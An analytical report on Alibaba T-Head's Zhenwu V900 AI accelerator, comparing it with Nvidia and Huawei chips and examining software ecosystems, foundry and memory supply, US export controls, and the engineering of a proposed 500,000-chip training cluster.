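Nvidia's chip for 2027 is Rubin, which succeeds the Blackwell generation and is listed by Epoch AI for the second half of 2026. Its memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B300, and its inter-chip bandwidth is twice the B300's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The estimates above put the V900 in a similar position. In FP8 it would run at about 0.5 to 1.8 times the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

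### How a larger system can make up for weaker chips

Few customers run a very large model on one chip, so they care about the speed of the whole system, and Huawei has built its strategy on that. 凤凰网's *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 960 supernode joins up to 4,096 chips and reaches 16 exaFLOPS (16,000 petaFLOPS) in FP4. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips, so a rack of B300s reaches 72 × 13.5 = 972 petaFLOPS. One B300 is 3.4 times as fast as a 960DT, but Huawei's supernode is about 16 times as fast as Nvidia's rack because it has 57 times as many chips.

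By the estimates above, a supernode of 1,000 V900s would reach 1.8 to 7.2 exaFLOPS. Anywhere in that range, it would be faster than the Nvidia rack but slower than the full Huawei supernode.

Adding up chips in this way gives only the theoretical maximum. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that the approach works well only if the chips can exchange information quickly enough. In Nvidia's rack, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others while all the rest do the same. Beyond the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second.

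Huawei can't provide full-speed links among thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, so it arranges them in levels. Its 8,192-chip design has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct connections, but data going to a distant pod passes through several switches shared with other traffic. So although each chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, much less may reach a distant pod.

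T-Head says that a thousand V900s will be able to communicate at full bandwidth, 赵 reports. If so, programmers would have to worry less about where in the supernode each part of a model sits. But this would be a big step up from the M890 generation, which offers full bandwidth across 64 chips, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*.

Mixture-of-experts models suit large supernodes. The operator can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and runs only a few. The chips then exchange many small messages, and the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more than its link bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks spreading the experts this way could partly make up for the slower Ascend chips, if the software keeps most of the traffic local.

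Huawei executive Yang Chaobin said that the company's UnifiedBus links let a cluster of 100,000 chips use 35% of its peak computing power, up from 20%, according to 李. At 35%, a 2-petaFLOPS chip does as much useful work as a 3.5-petaFLOPS chip does at 20%. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports a larger gain, of 2.75 times, from a Huawei laboratory's simulation comparing 4,000-chip supernodes with ordinary eight-chip servers. Both figures come from Huawei, and Epoch AI finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that large systems make up for the weakness of their chips.

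Large systems also need optical parts, which turn electrical signals into light, to link their racks. Huawei says that a new type, mounted close to the chips, lets it replace 48,000 optical modules in the 960 supernode with 5,500 units and save more than 550 kilowatts. That saving is about 134 watts per chip.

Huawei has also scaled back its plans. Before the September announcement, Epoch AI listed the 960 supernode at 15,488 chips, nearly four times the number Huawei then announced. The 950-generation machine Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, 董 reports, although the full design has 8,192. Still, Huawei has far more experience than Alibaba in selling such machines. It has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne.

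Commenting on the V900 launch, Neil Shah, a vice president at the market research firm Counterpoint, told Chan that using extra computing power to make up for the chips' limits "helps China stay strong locally". Huawei's figures support this on peak speed. Parv Sharma, a senior analyst at Counterpoint, added that how far the gap with the United States narrows will depend on China's foundries as well as on chip design. This seriously limits Shah's argument, because making up for slow chips with more chips requires foundries that can produce enough of them.

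### The cost of leaving CUDA

A faster chip can still be a bad purchase if the customer's software runs poorly on it. Most AI software was developed on Nvidia's CUDA platform. Researchers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where multiplying two matrices takes one line of code. The framework then calls a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular chip. CUDA includes a huge number of these kernels, along with tools for finding errors and coordinating thousands of chips.

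Teams that use only standard operations can switch fairly easily, because the framework can call another maker's kernels instead. But if a team has written its own CUDA kernels, perhaps for a new way of handling long texts, it has to rewrite and tune them for the new chip, then check that the results still match. Small rounding differences that may be harmless in one calculation can disrupt a training run that repeats it millions of times.

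A chip's actual speed depends heavily on software tuning. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change speed by more than a factor of ten on identical hardware. If a team got 40% of peak speed from an H200 after years of tuning, and 20% from a V900 at first, the H200 would deliver 0.8 petaFLOPS in FP8. The V900 would deliver 0.72, even using the highest estimate of its peak speed.

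DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips. This shows that a skilled team can fail even with the chipmaker's help, though results on Huawei's hardware may not predict how T-Head's will do.

T-Head's answer is a software stack called SAIL. According to 钟, customers can use PyTorch and several other popular frameworks on it without changing their code. That is plausible for teams that use only standard operations, but much less so for teams with their own CUDA kernels. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reported that T-Head made the stack open source in July 2026.

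Open code lets customers write a missing kernel or improve a slow one themselves instead of waiting for T-Head. They can also trace errors through every layer of the software, and they are less likely to be stranded if T-Head stops supporting an old chip. Open code also makes it easier for the maintainers of PyTorch and similar projects to support Zhenwu chips.

But publishing the code doesn't convert existing CUDA kernels or provide engineers to improve the software. Customers also still depend on one supplier, since software tuned for Zhenwu chips is of little use on others. CUDA became dominant even though it is largely closed. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's advantage to a feedback loop in which leading AI companies push the chips to their limits and expose problems, which Nvidia then fixes.

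Huawei opened its software stack, CANN, before T-Head opened its own. CANN now has 5,270 monthly active developers, AsiaOne reports, and 61% of its developers come from outside Huawei, according to 财经网. But Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and says Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

T-Head can start such a loop in-house with the Qwen team. The software also appears to work with models from outside Alibaba. By August 2026, Alibaba Cloud was using M890 supernodes to serve Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But serving a model is inference, and DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend was in training.

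## Who can make the chip: foundries, memory and export controls

T-Head designs the V900 but has no factory, so the number of V900s that reach customers depends on a foundry that can make the processor, a supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a company that can join the two in one package. US export controls affect all three steps, but packaging much less than the other two.

### From a design to a working accelerator

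T-Head's work on the chip ends at tape-out, when it sends the finished layout to a foundry. Even design depends partly on foreign suppliers. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ma Jihua, who counts chip design software among China's remaining bottlenecks.

The foundry prints the layout onto round silicon wafers, layer by layer, by shining light through patterned masks, a process called lithography. It then cuts each wafer into small rectangles called dies. Logic dies do the calculations.

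Better lithography machines print smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip, so more fit on a die. Export controls keep the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC, China's largest foundry, partly gets around this by exposing the same layer several times on older machines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that SMIC's newest 7-nanometre process matches the density of N6, an older process of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. But each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, and TSMC now has denser processes. Epoch AI puts SMIC's process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin at about 224 million.

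A designer can make up for low density with a larger die, but larger dies fail more often. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so if there are *D* per square millimetre, the share of dies of area *A* without a defect is about e^(−*DA*). In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. If the chip is built from two 400 mm² dies, the manufacturer can test them first and pair only the good ones, so it gets almost three times as many chips from a wafer. This is probably why Huawei uses two dies of about that size in the Ascend 950.

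Packaging places the HBM stacks right beside the logic dies on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. A failed package is expensive because it can waste good logic dies and scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes in part of its model that one package in five fails.

| Step | Main US restriction | What Chinese designers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies from a foreign foundry | The foundry must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip | Order chips that fall outside the restriction |
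| Logic dies from a Chinese foundry | No sales of the most advanced lithography machines | Use SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes |
| HBM | No sales of foreign HBM to China, under controls from December 2024 | Use stockpiles, smuggled memory or the first Chinese HBM |
| Packaging | Checks on packaging companies abroad, but few limits on the tools | Have chips packaged in China |

China is strongest in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms for decades, and Epoch AI found that US controls don't explicitly cover many of the tools needed even for advanced stacking.

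### Who makes Zhenwu chips

Alibaba has not said which foundry makes the V900. Bloomberg reported in September that it was unclear whether Alibaba works with SMIC, according to ChinaTechNews.

TSMC is an unlikely choice for a new Chinese AI chip because of the presumption in the table. The presumption exists partly because companies have used other companies to hide their purchases. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. A US rule of November 2026 reduced the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

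The best evidence for a Chinese manufacturer is more than a year old. Reuters' *Alibaba Develops New AI Inference Chip* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Alibaba was testing an AI chip made by a Chinese company, and that TSMC had made an earlier one. The report did not name the new chip or its manufacturer. The chip may have been the one Alibaba later launched as the 810E, which appeared on state television the month after the report.

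If a Chinese foundry makes the V900 on a 7-nanometre-class process, it is probably SMIC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only foundry of that class. This inference relies on elimination, so it fails if T-Head uses an older process or has found a way to manufacture abroad.

Alibaba may still be a TSMC customer for other chips. TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026) cites sources who told Nikkei that TSMC may make the C950, a 5-nanometre chip. The C950 is a general-purpose processor rather than an accelerator, so this is little evidence of who makes the V900.

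Making the chip at SMIC would mean joining a long queue. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and has been raising prices.

SMIC doesn't publish how much of its output could go into AI accelerators. The Chinese electronics newspaper CENA reports a monthly capacity of about 1.1 million wafers, counted as if all were the older 8-inch size, but this covers every process the company runs. SMIC's recent growth is also a poor guide, because it can earn a lot from the AI boom without making many more accelerators. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports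 that demand for AI-related chips grew faster than the company had expected. The examples are controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, a type common in power supplies. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in August that a single rack of 72 accelerators contains more than 16,000 power components.

The schedule is tight whoever makes the chip. On 20 August Wu said that T-Head's "second-generation" chip would begin tape-out and production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). He presumably meant the V900, since the M890 was already on sale. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip in its model of Huawei's production. If the same holds for T-Head, chips sold by the end of March 2027 need wafers started by the end of October 2026. T-Head was still testing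 samples at the conference, less than six weeks before that deadline. Either Alibaba ordered production wafers before it had much time to find errors, or it will have few chips to sell in the first quarter.

### Memory may be the tighter limit

Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, ahead of logic dies. The same shortage affects T-Head.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. That leaves 2.6 million stacks for everyone else. An 810E has 96 gigabytes of memory and would need six stacks, so the remainder is enough for about 430,000 chips. Alibaba reported shipping 560,000 Zhenwu chips by May 2026. If those chips had at least as much memory as an 810E, either Alibaba had another source, perhaps earlier purchases, or Huawei's share was smaller than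 Epoch AI assumes.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Chinese designers will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, chiefly CXMT. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's monthly HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027.

Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing fast, but from a very low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get enough Chinese HBM in 2026 for 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes. In the same model, Huawei takes three quarters of CXMT's output and all the output of XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. That would leave about 6.8 million gigabytes for Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Biren and others. If Alibaba got all of it, it would have enough for about 31,000 V900s, which use 216 gigabytes each. Even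 five times as much memory in 2027 would be enough for fewer than 160,000 chips, while Alibaba says that a single cluster can hold 500,000.

The figure for 2026 may be too high. It is based on the assumption that the Chinese producers already supply HBM3-class memory, which Huawei's chip needs. But in May 2026, CENA reported that CXMT was still developing HBM3 and planned to mass-produce it in 2027.

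The V900's memory capacity is another difficulty, because it may require 36-gigabyte stacks. The three Zhenwu chips have 96, 144 and 216 gigabytes of memory, which would fit six stacks of 16, 24 and 36 gigabytes respectively. This is a guess about the V900, because nine stacks of 24 gigabytes would also total 216. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has room for four stacks, so its 144-gigabyte version would also need 36-gigabyte stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship only the 96-gigabyte version in 2026.

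T-Head could also avoid HBM, as Huawei probably did in the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use memory similar to that in phones. Such memory is easier to get than HBM but slower. T-Head has not published the type or speed of the V900's memory.

### How many chips Alibaba has shipped

Alibaba had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips as of May 2026, when it had at least 400 external customers, including China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and SPD Bank, according to China Daily. The number of customers had passed 650 by early August. Alibaba did not update the shipment figure in September, so some reports on the new chip's launch used the one from May.

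The number of customers is a weak measure of growth. Alibaba had already reported "more than 400" customers in January, according to TechNode, so either it gained few before May or it reused an old figure. A customer may also rent only a few chips through Alibaba Cloud or use thousands.

Alibaba's shipment figure of 560,000 chips has no breakdown by model, and the total computing power depends heavily on the mix. If all the chips were 810Es, and each matched Nvidia's H20, they would equal about 84,000 of Nvidia's H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. If a quarter were M890s, which are three times as fast as the 810E, the total would be about 126,000. The first estimate is probably closer, since Alibaba launched the M890 on the day it gave the shipment figure. For comparison, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 alone.

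Alibaba also hasn't said how many of the chips it uses itself, how many it shipped each year, or how many are still running. The split between its own use and outside sales matters most for judging demand, because Alibaba can install Zhenwu chips in its own data centres even if better ones are available.

Wu expects annual shipments to grow significantly, but the reports of his speech give no figure. He also said worldwide shortages of data centre parts limit how fast Alibaba can add computing power.

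The prospectus for T-Head's planned Hong Kong listing may provide more detail. T-Head filed confidentially for the listing on 11 September, 11 days before the launch, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). A prospectus normally gives a company's revenue and shows how much it depends on its largest customers and suppliers. The planned listing also gives Alibaba a reason to make its chips look as good as possible.

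### What Alibaba may buy from Nvidia

Alibaba needs fewer of its own chips if it can buy or rent Nvidia's. Whether it can depends on the US and Chinese governments, which have both changed their positions repeatedly.

In April 2025 the US government began to require an export licence even for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. In July it agreed to grant licences, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

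The faster H200 followed a similar course. For years US officials presumed that they would reject any application to sell such chips to China. A rule in force since 15 January 2026 replaced this with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The seller must show that the United States has enough supply. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register, a US laboratory must test every shipment, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume.

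Despite US permission, ByteDance and Tencent were under instructions in August to keep their first H200s in Hong Kong instead of bringing them to the mainland, according to Stan (2026) in *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia’s RTX Pro 5500*. Stan mainly covers a 27 September report by The Information that China's technology ministry had asked companies how many RTX Pro 5500s they wanted and had told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Neither Reuters nor Stan's outlet could confirm the report. Even if it is right, the RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card with 84 gigabytes of memory, so the card would not replace an H200 in training a very large model.

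Alibaba launched the chip in the week Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump. ChinaTechNews reported that the two governments agreed that week to set up a dialogue on AI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, was due at the state dinner. A strong Chinese chip helps Beijing argue that it can do without Nvidia, but the timing may be a coincidence, since Alibaba also held its 2025 conference in September.

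By 19 November Nvidia had said that it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Huang had resigned a week earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, which had raised security concerns in Washington.

### The November rule on rented chips

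Until November 2026, Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's best chips by renting them abroad. A Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. A Chinese company could not buy restricted chips for its own data centre there without a licence. In guidance dated 31 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), stressed that the licence requirement covers companies with a Chinese parent.

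The new rule closes this route by controlling the supply of the chips. A supplier now needs a US licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. It also needs one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the US. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

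Morrison Foerster states that the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect 90 days after its release. The law firm's alert is the better source because it came out the day the rule was published and covers it in detail.

Alibaba said on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres abroad, and that it was still assessing the consequences, Chan reports. The company could put Zhenwu chips in those data centres instead, but that would leave fewer for customers in China, and Wu says demand already far exceeds what Alibaba can supply.

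Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which also targets chip rentals, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. A law would be harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule, which a later administration could withdraw.

### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

The evidence that export controls slow Chinese AI is mostly about quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI attributes much of this gap to the controls, which limit the number of chips by restricting access to memory and lithography machines, and also limit the speed of each chip.

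Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that chips rented abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If China lost all of that, the remaining supply would have to grow by about half to make up for it.

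The opposite view is that controls speed up China's own chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. SMIC's net profit more than doubled in the third quarter, and Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue. Observers quoted by Ma in the state-run Global Times call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether or not Washington relaxes its rules. Zhang cites estimates from Bernstein Research that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's rises from about 40% to 50%.

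Market shares can't settle the question, because Chinese chipmakers can gain share in a shrinking market. Suppose Chinese companies bought 100 units of computing power in 2025, 40 of them from Nvidia. If Nvidia then sold 6 units and other suppliers sold 69, Nvidia's share would be 8%, and the total would have fallen by a quarter. If other suppliers instead doubled their sales to 120 units and Nvidia sold 10, Nvidia's share would still be about 8%, but the total would have grown by 30%.

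The two views also apply to different periods. On the same earnings call, Lau said that in the longer run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips, and that the industry was progressing very fast. But that shift could take a long time. Epoch AI calculates that, even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028. Until then, the controls will probably deprive Chinese AI companies of more computing power than they add. The controls bring T-Head customers who can't get Nvidia's chips, but they also limit how many chips it can make for them.

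## The 500,000-chip cluster

Alibaba says a single cluster can scale to 500,000 V900s, the largest size its new network design supports. Alibaba has not said it will build a cluster of that size, and it has named no site, date or customer for one.

### A design limit without a construction plan

In their reports of the launch, 澎湃新闻 and 赵 both wrote that a cluster "can scale" to 500,000 chips, and Alibaba Cloud used the same phrase on 19 November, according to 凤凰网. The plan sounds firmer in ChinaTechNews, where Wu says the resulting machine "will power" the training and inference of frontier models. In 澎湃新闻's version, the cluster "can be used" for that work, so Wu was probably describing its purpose.

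A limit like 500,000 chips has little to do with the size of the clusters a company actually runs. In August 钟 reported that Alibaba's existing network, HPN 8.0, supported 130,000 chips of mixed types in one cluster and could be extended to a million. The limit announced in September is lower than that million, unless Alibaba counts the two differently. A year before Alibaba's announcement, Huawei Cloud (2025) claimed a limit of 500,000 to 1 million chips.

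Alibaba plans to add three overseas cloud locations within 12 months and enlarge its data centres in seven places, according to 中财网's *阿里云栖大会引爆AIDC新周期 磐久超节点加速国产算力替代* (2026), but nothing ties these projects to a 500,000-chip cluster. The buildings may be easier to supply than the chips. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud plans to more than double global modular data center capacity* (2026) reported that the company can set up a large AI data centre from standard modules in about 100 days, but one full cluster would take almost as many V900s as all the Zhenwu chips Alibaba had shipped by May 2026.

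### Inside a supernode

T-Head links the chips in a supernode with its own switch chip, the ICN Switch. If a switch chip has 64 ports, 64 accelerators can each connect to it with one link and reach any other through that single switch. Adding switches in parallel increases bandwidth but doesn't connect more accelerators. For a larger group, each switch can use 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for a second layer of switches. With 64 switches in the first layer, this connects 64 × 32 = 2,048 accelerators at full bandwidth.

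T-Head hasn't published the V900's layout, but it needs something like this two-layer layout, or a switch with many more ports, to join more than 1,000 chips. A second layer adds delay because a message may pass through three switches. With 64 M890 chips, the delay is under 150 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). LeiTech reports a round trip of nearly 3,000 nanoseconds in Huawei's 1,024-chip supernode. The two companies may have measured different things, but a V900 supernode will probably respond more slowly than an M890 one.

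The shared memory depends on unified addressing, which gives every byte in the supernode its own address. Part of the address identifies the chip and the rest identifies a place in that chip's memory. When a program on chip 7 reads from chip 812, the switches use the address to forward the request. Reading from a distant chip still takes longer than reading from local memory, so 凤凰网科技's *WAIC最安静的展品，和750个轰鸣的机房* (2026) can't be literally right when it claims that a trillion-parameter model runs as smoothly on Huawei's supernode as on one card.

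### Between supernodes

T-Head's Panmai card connects each server to the data centre network that links the supernodes. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) to copy data from one machine's memory to another's without occupying either machine's main processor. The current model, the Panmai 920, moves 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second and was in mass production by April, according to *Ali Pingtou Brother released the first smart network card Panmai 920* (2026).

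Alibaba hasn't said which Panmai card the V900 servers will use. If each V900 had its own Panmai 920, the chip's links inside the supernode would be 24 times as fast as its link to the outside.

The servers also contain T-Head's Zhenyue controller, which manages solid-state drives. It assigns data to memory cells, corrects errors and spreads wear across the cells. A training cluster reads its training text from these drives and regularly saves the model's state to them.

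### How a training job is divided

Engineers have four main ways to divide a training job among chips, and they usually combine them.

| Division | What each chip or group holds | What it exchanges | Where the traffic fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | A full copy of the model, and its own share of the text | Corrections to the parameters, once per step | Data centre network |
| By layer | Several consecutive layers of the model | Results at the boundary with the next group | Either |
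| Within a layer | A slice of each table of parameters | Partial results, several times per layer | Supernode |
| By expert | Some of the experts | Data for each token, to its experts and back | Preferably the supernode |

If engineers divide a model by layer, each group of chips passes one layer's results to the next group. Suppose the model represents each token with 16,384 two-byte numbers, and a group processes 8,192 tokens at a time. The results then take up 0.27 gigabytes, and passing them on takes about 5 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

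If they divide it within each layer, the chips have to combine results of that size about four times per layer. In a model with 100 layers, each chip sends roughly 200 gigabytes. That takes over four seconds at the Panmai 920's speed and about 0.2 seconds at 1,200 gigabytes per second, so this division is practical only inside a supernode.

Dividing the model by expert also creates heavy traffic. If the router picks eight experts for each token, all on other chips, processing the same 8,192 tokens sends 2.1 gigabytes out and 2.1 back at every layer that has experts.

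Dividing by layer needs little bandwidth but leaves chips idle, because the last group can't start until the earlier ones have finished. Software reduces the waiting by cutting the work into pieces and sending them through one after another. With eight groups and 32 pieces, the job takes 39 rounds. Each group works in 32 of them and is idle 18% of the time.

A natural arrangement for the V900 would be to give each supernode a full copy of the model, use the other three divisions inside it, and divide the text among the supernodes. Only parameter corrections would then cross the slower network.

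Even that traffic limits how far the cluster can usefully grow, because adding supernodes shortens the calculation but not the exchange of corrections between them. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, the top of Alibaba's planned range, the corrections total 20,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 20 gigabytes per chip in a supernode of 1,000 chips. Each chip sends about twice that amount to pool its corrections with the other supernodes, which takes 0.8 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

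If the calculation for one step takes 60 seconds on 10 supernodes, it takes 1.2 seconds on 500. The exchange adds 0.8 seconds in both cases, so the step shrinks from 60.8 seconds to 2, and the job runs about 30 times as fast on 50 times as many chips. Engineers can run some of the exchange during the calculation, or process more text in each step. But past a certain point, extra text in a step improves the model less and less.

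### What 108 petabytes of memory is for

Half a million chips with 216 gigabytes of memory each have 108 petabytes in total. No program could use this as a single memory, because unified addressing works only within a supernode.

The cluster also has far more memory than one model needs. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy, two for the correction, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the corrections. Ten trillion parameters would therefore take up 160,000 gigabytes, which fits in one supernode of 1,000 V900s with 56,000 gigabytes left for intermediate results. The full cluster could hold 675 times as much as the 160,000 gigabytes, so a company would build the other 499 supernodes for speed, or to run many separate jobs for customers.

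### A failure every six minutes

The more chips a job uses, the more often one of them breaks. The best-known figures come from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. That is about one every three hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 500,000 would have an interruption about every six minutes.

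The real rate for the V900 could be lower, because Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to hardware, and the rest, such as software bugs, might not grow in proportion to the number of chips. It could also be higher, because the H100 was an established product and nobody has yet run the V900 in large numbers.

The usual protection against failures is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. After a failure, the software loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving more often reduces the work to repeat but takes more time away from training. Under a standard rule, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × *s* × *f*), where *s* is the time to save and *f* is the average time between failures.

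For 10 trillion parameters, the precise copy and the averages come to 120,000 gigabytes. If one supernode saves all of this, and each of its chips has a drive that writes 6 gigabytes per second, saving takes 20 seconds. The rule gives an interval of about two minutes between saves, and the cluster loses a third of its time to saving and repeated work. But all 500 supernodes hold the same data, so each can save a five-hundredth of it in a fraction of a second. If coordination raises the total to one second, the best interval is 27 seconds and the loss falls to about 7%.

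Restarting is the harder problem. The software has to find the faulty chip, remove it from the job, load the checkpoint and reconnect everything. If this takes ten minutes and a chip fails every six minutes on average, only about one restart in five finishes before the next failure. So a cluster of this size can't stop entirely every time a chip fails, however quickly it saves checkpoints.

Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a system that, when something fails, removes only the affected copy of the model from the job while the other copies keep training. This cut the pause after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

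The same idea suits the V900's design, since each supernode can hold a full copy of the model. At Meta's failure rate, a supernode of 1,000 chips would break down about every two days. If each took ten minutes to recover, fewer than two of the 500 would be down at any moment, on average. A recovering supernode could fetch the current state from a healthy one in a few seconds, because each chip needs only 120 gigabytes.

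This works only if the supernode has spare parts already installed. If a supernode had to wait a day for a technician, it would be out of action about a third of the time. ByteDance keeps spare machines switched on and ready to join, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The paper reports 97% useful training time over three months on a much smaller job of 9,600 chips.

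Alibaba Cloud's *Highlights from Apsara Conference 2025* claims better results at a larger scale, with 99% effective training time on a platform of 100,000 GPUs. If all of them ran a single job and failed as often as Meta's, the job would be interrupted every half hour and would have to recover within 18 seconds each time to reach 99%. The figure is more plausible as an average over many smaller jobs.

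### What Alibaba already runs

By July, the Panjiu AL128, the server with 128 M890 chips, was serving Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models on Bailian, according to *聚焦WAIC｜平头哥真武芯片与阿里云磐久超节点服务器入选2026 WAIC“镇馆之宝”* (徐, 2026). Bailian is the platform through which Alibaba's customers use AI models.

Alibaba Group described the bandwidth inside the server in petabytes per second, while 徐 used petabits, which are eight times smaller. With 128 chips at 800 gigabytes per second each, the total is about 0.1 petabytes per second, or 0.8 petabits per second, so 徐's unit is the plausible one.

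TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026) reported that Alibaba rents out 64-chip M890 supernodes and installed the first of them in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba added a second location, Zhongwei, on 7 December, according to 快科技's *阿里云真武M890超节点新增中卫可用区，单集群可达十万卡* (2026). The Zhongwei machines use the Panmai 920, and Alibaba says that up to 100,000 M890s can work there as one cluster. The size of the largest cluster any customer has used is unknown.

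TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* reported that only users in Inner Mongolia could rent the first machines. This looks like a misunderstanding, since the machines are in Ulanqab but cloud customers connect to them over the internet. TechRadar also found no public price, no power-use figure and hardly any independent speed tests. Without a price, outsiders can't tell whether renting 64 M890s is cheaper than renting fewer Nvidia chips.

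Alibaba says that one 64-chip unit can run models of up to 10 trillion parameters. The unit has 9,216 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a model that large only if it is stored at about 4 bits per parameter, taking some 5,300 gigabytes. At 8 bits, the parameters alone would need 10,000 gigabytes. The largest models known to run on the service, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, are less than a third the size of a 10-trillion-parameter model.

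### Clusters of similar size

A cluster of 500,000 V900s would have about as many chips as one Amazon has already built for the AI company Anthropic. In October 2025 Amazon said that this cluster, Project Rainier, was running with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Rainier also has two levels: fast links join 64 chips into what Amazon calls an UltraServer, and a network joins the UltraServers across several data centres. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2025. Both figures are over a year old, so the largest clusters may well be bigger by now.

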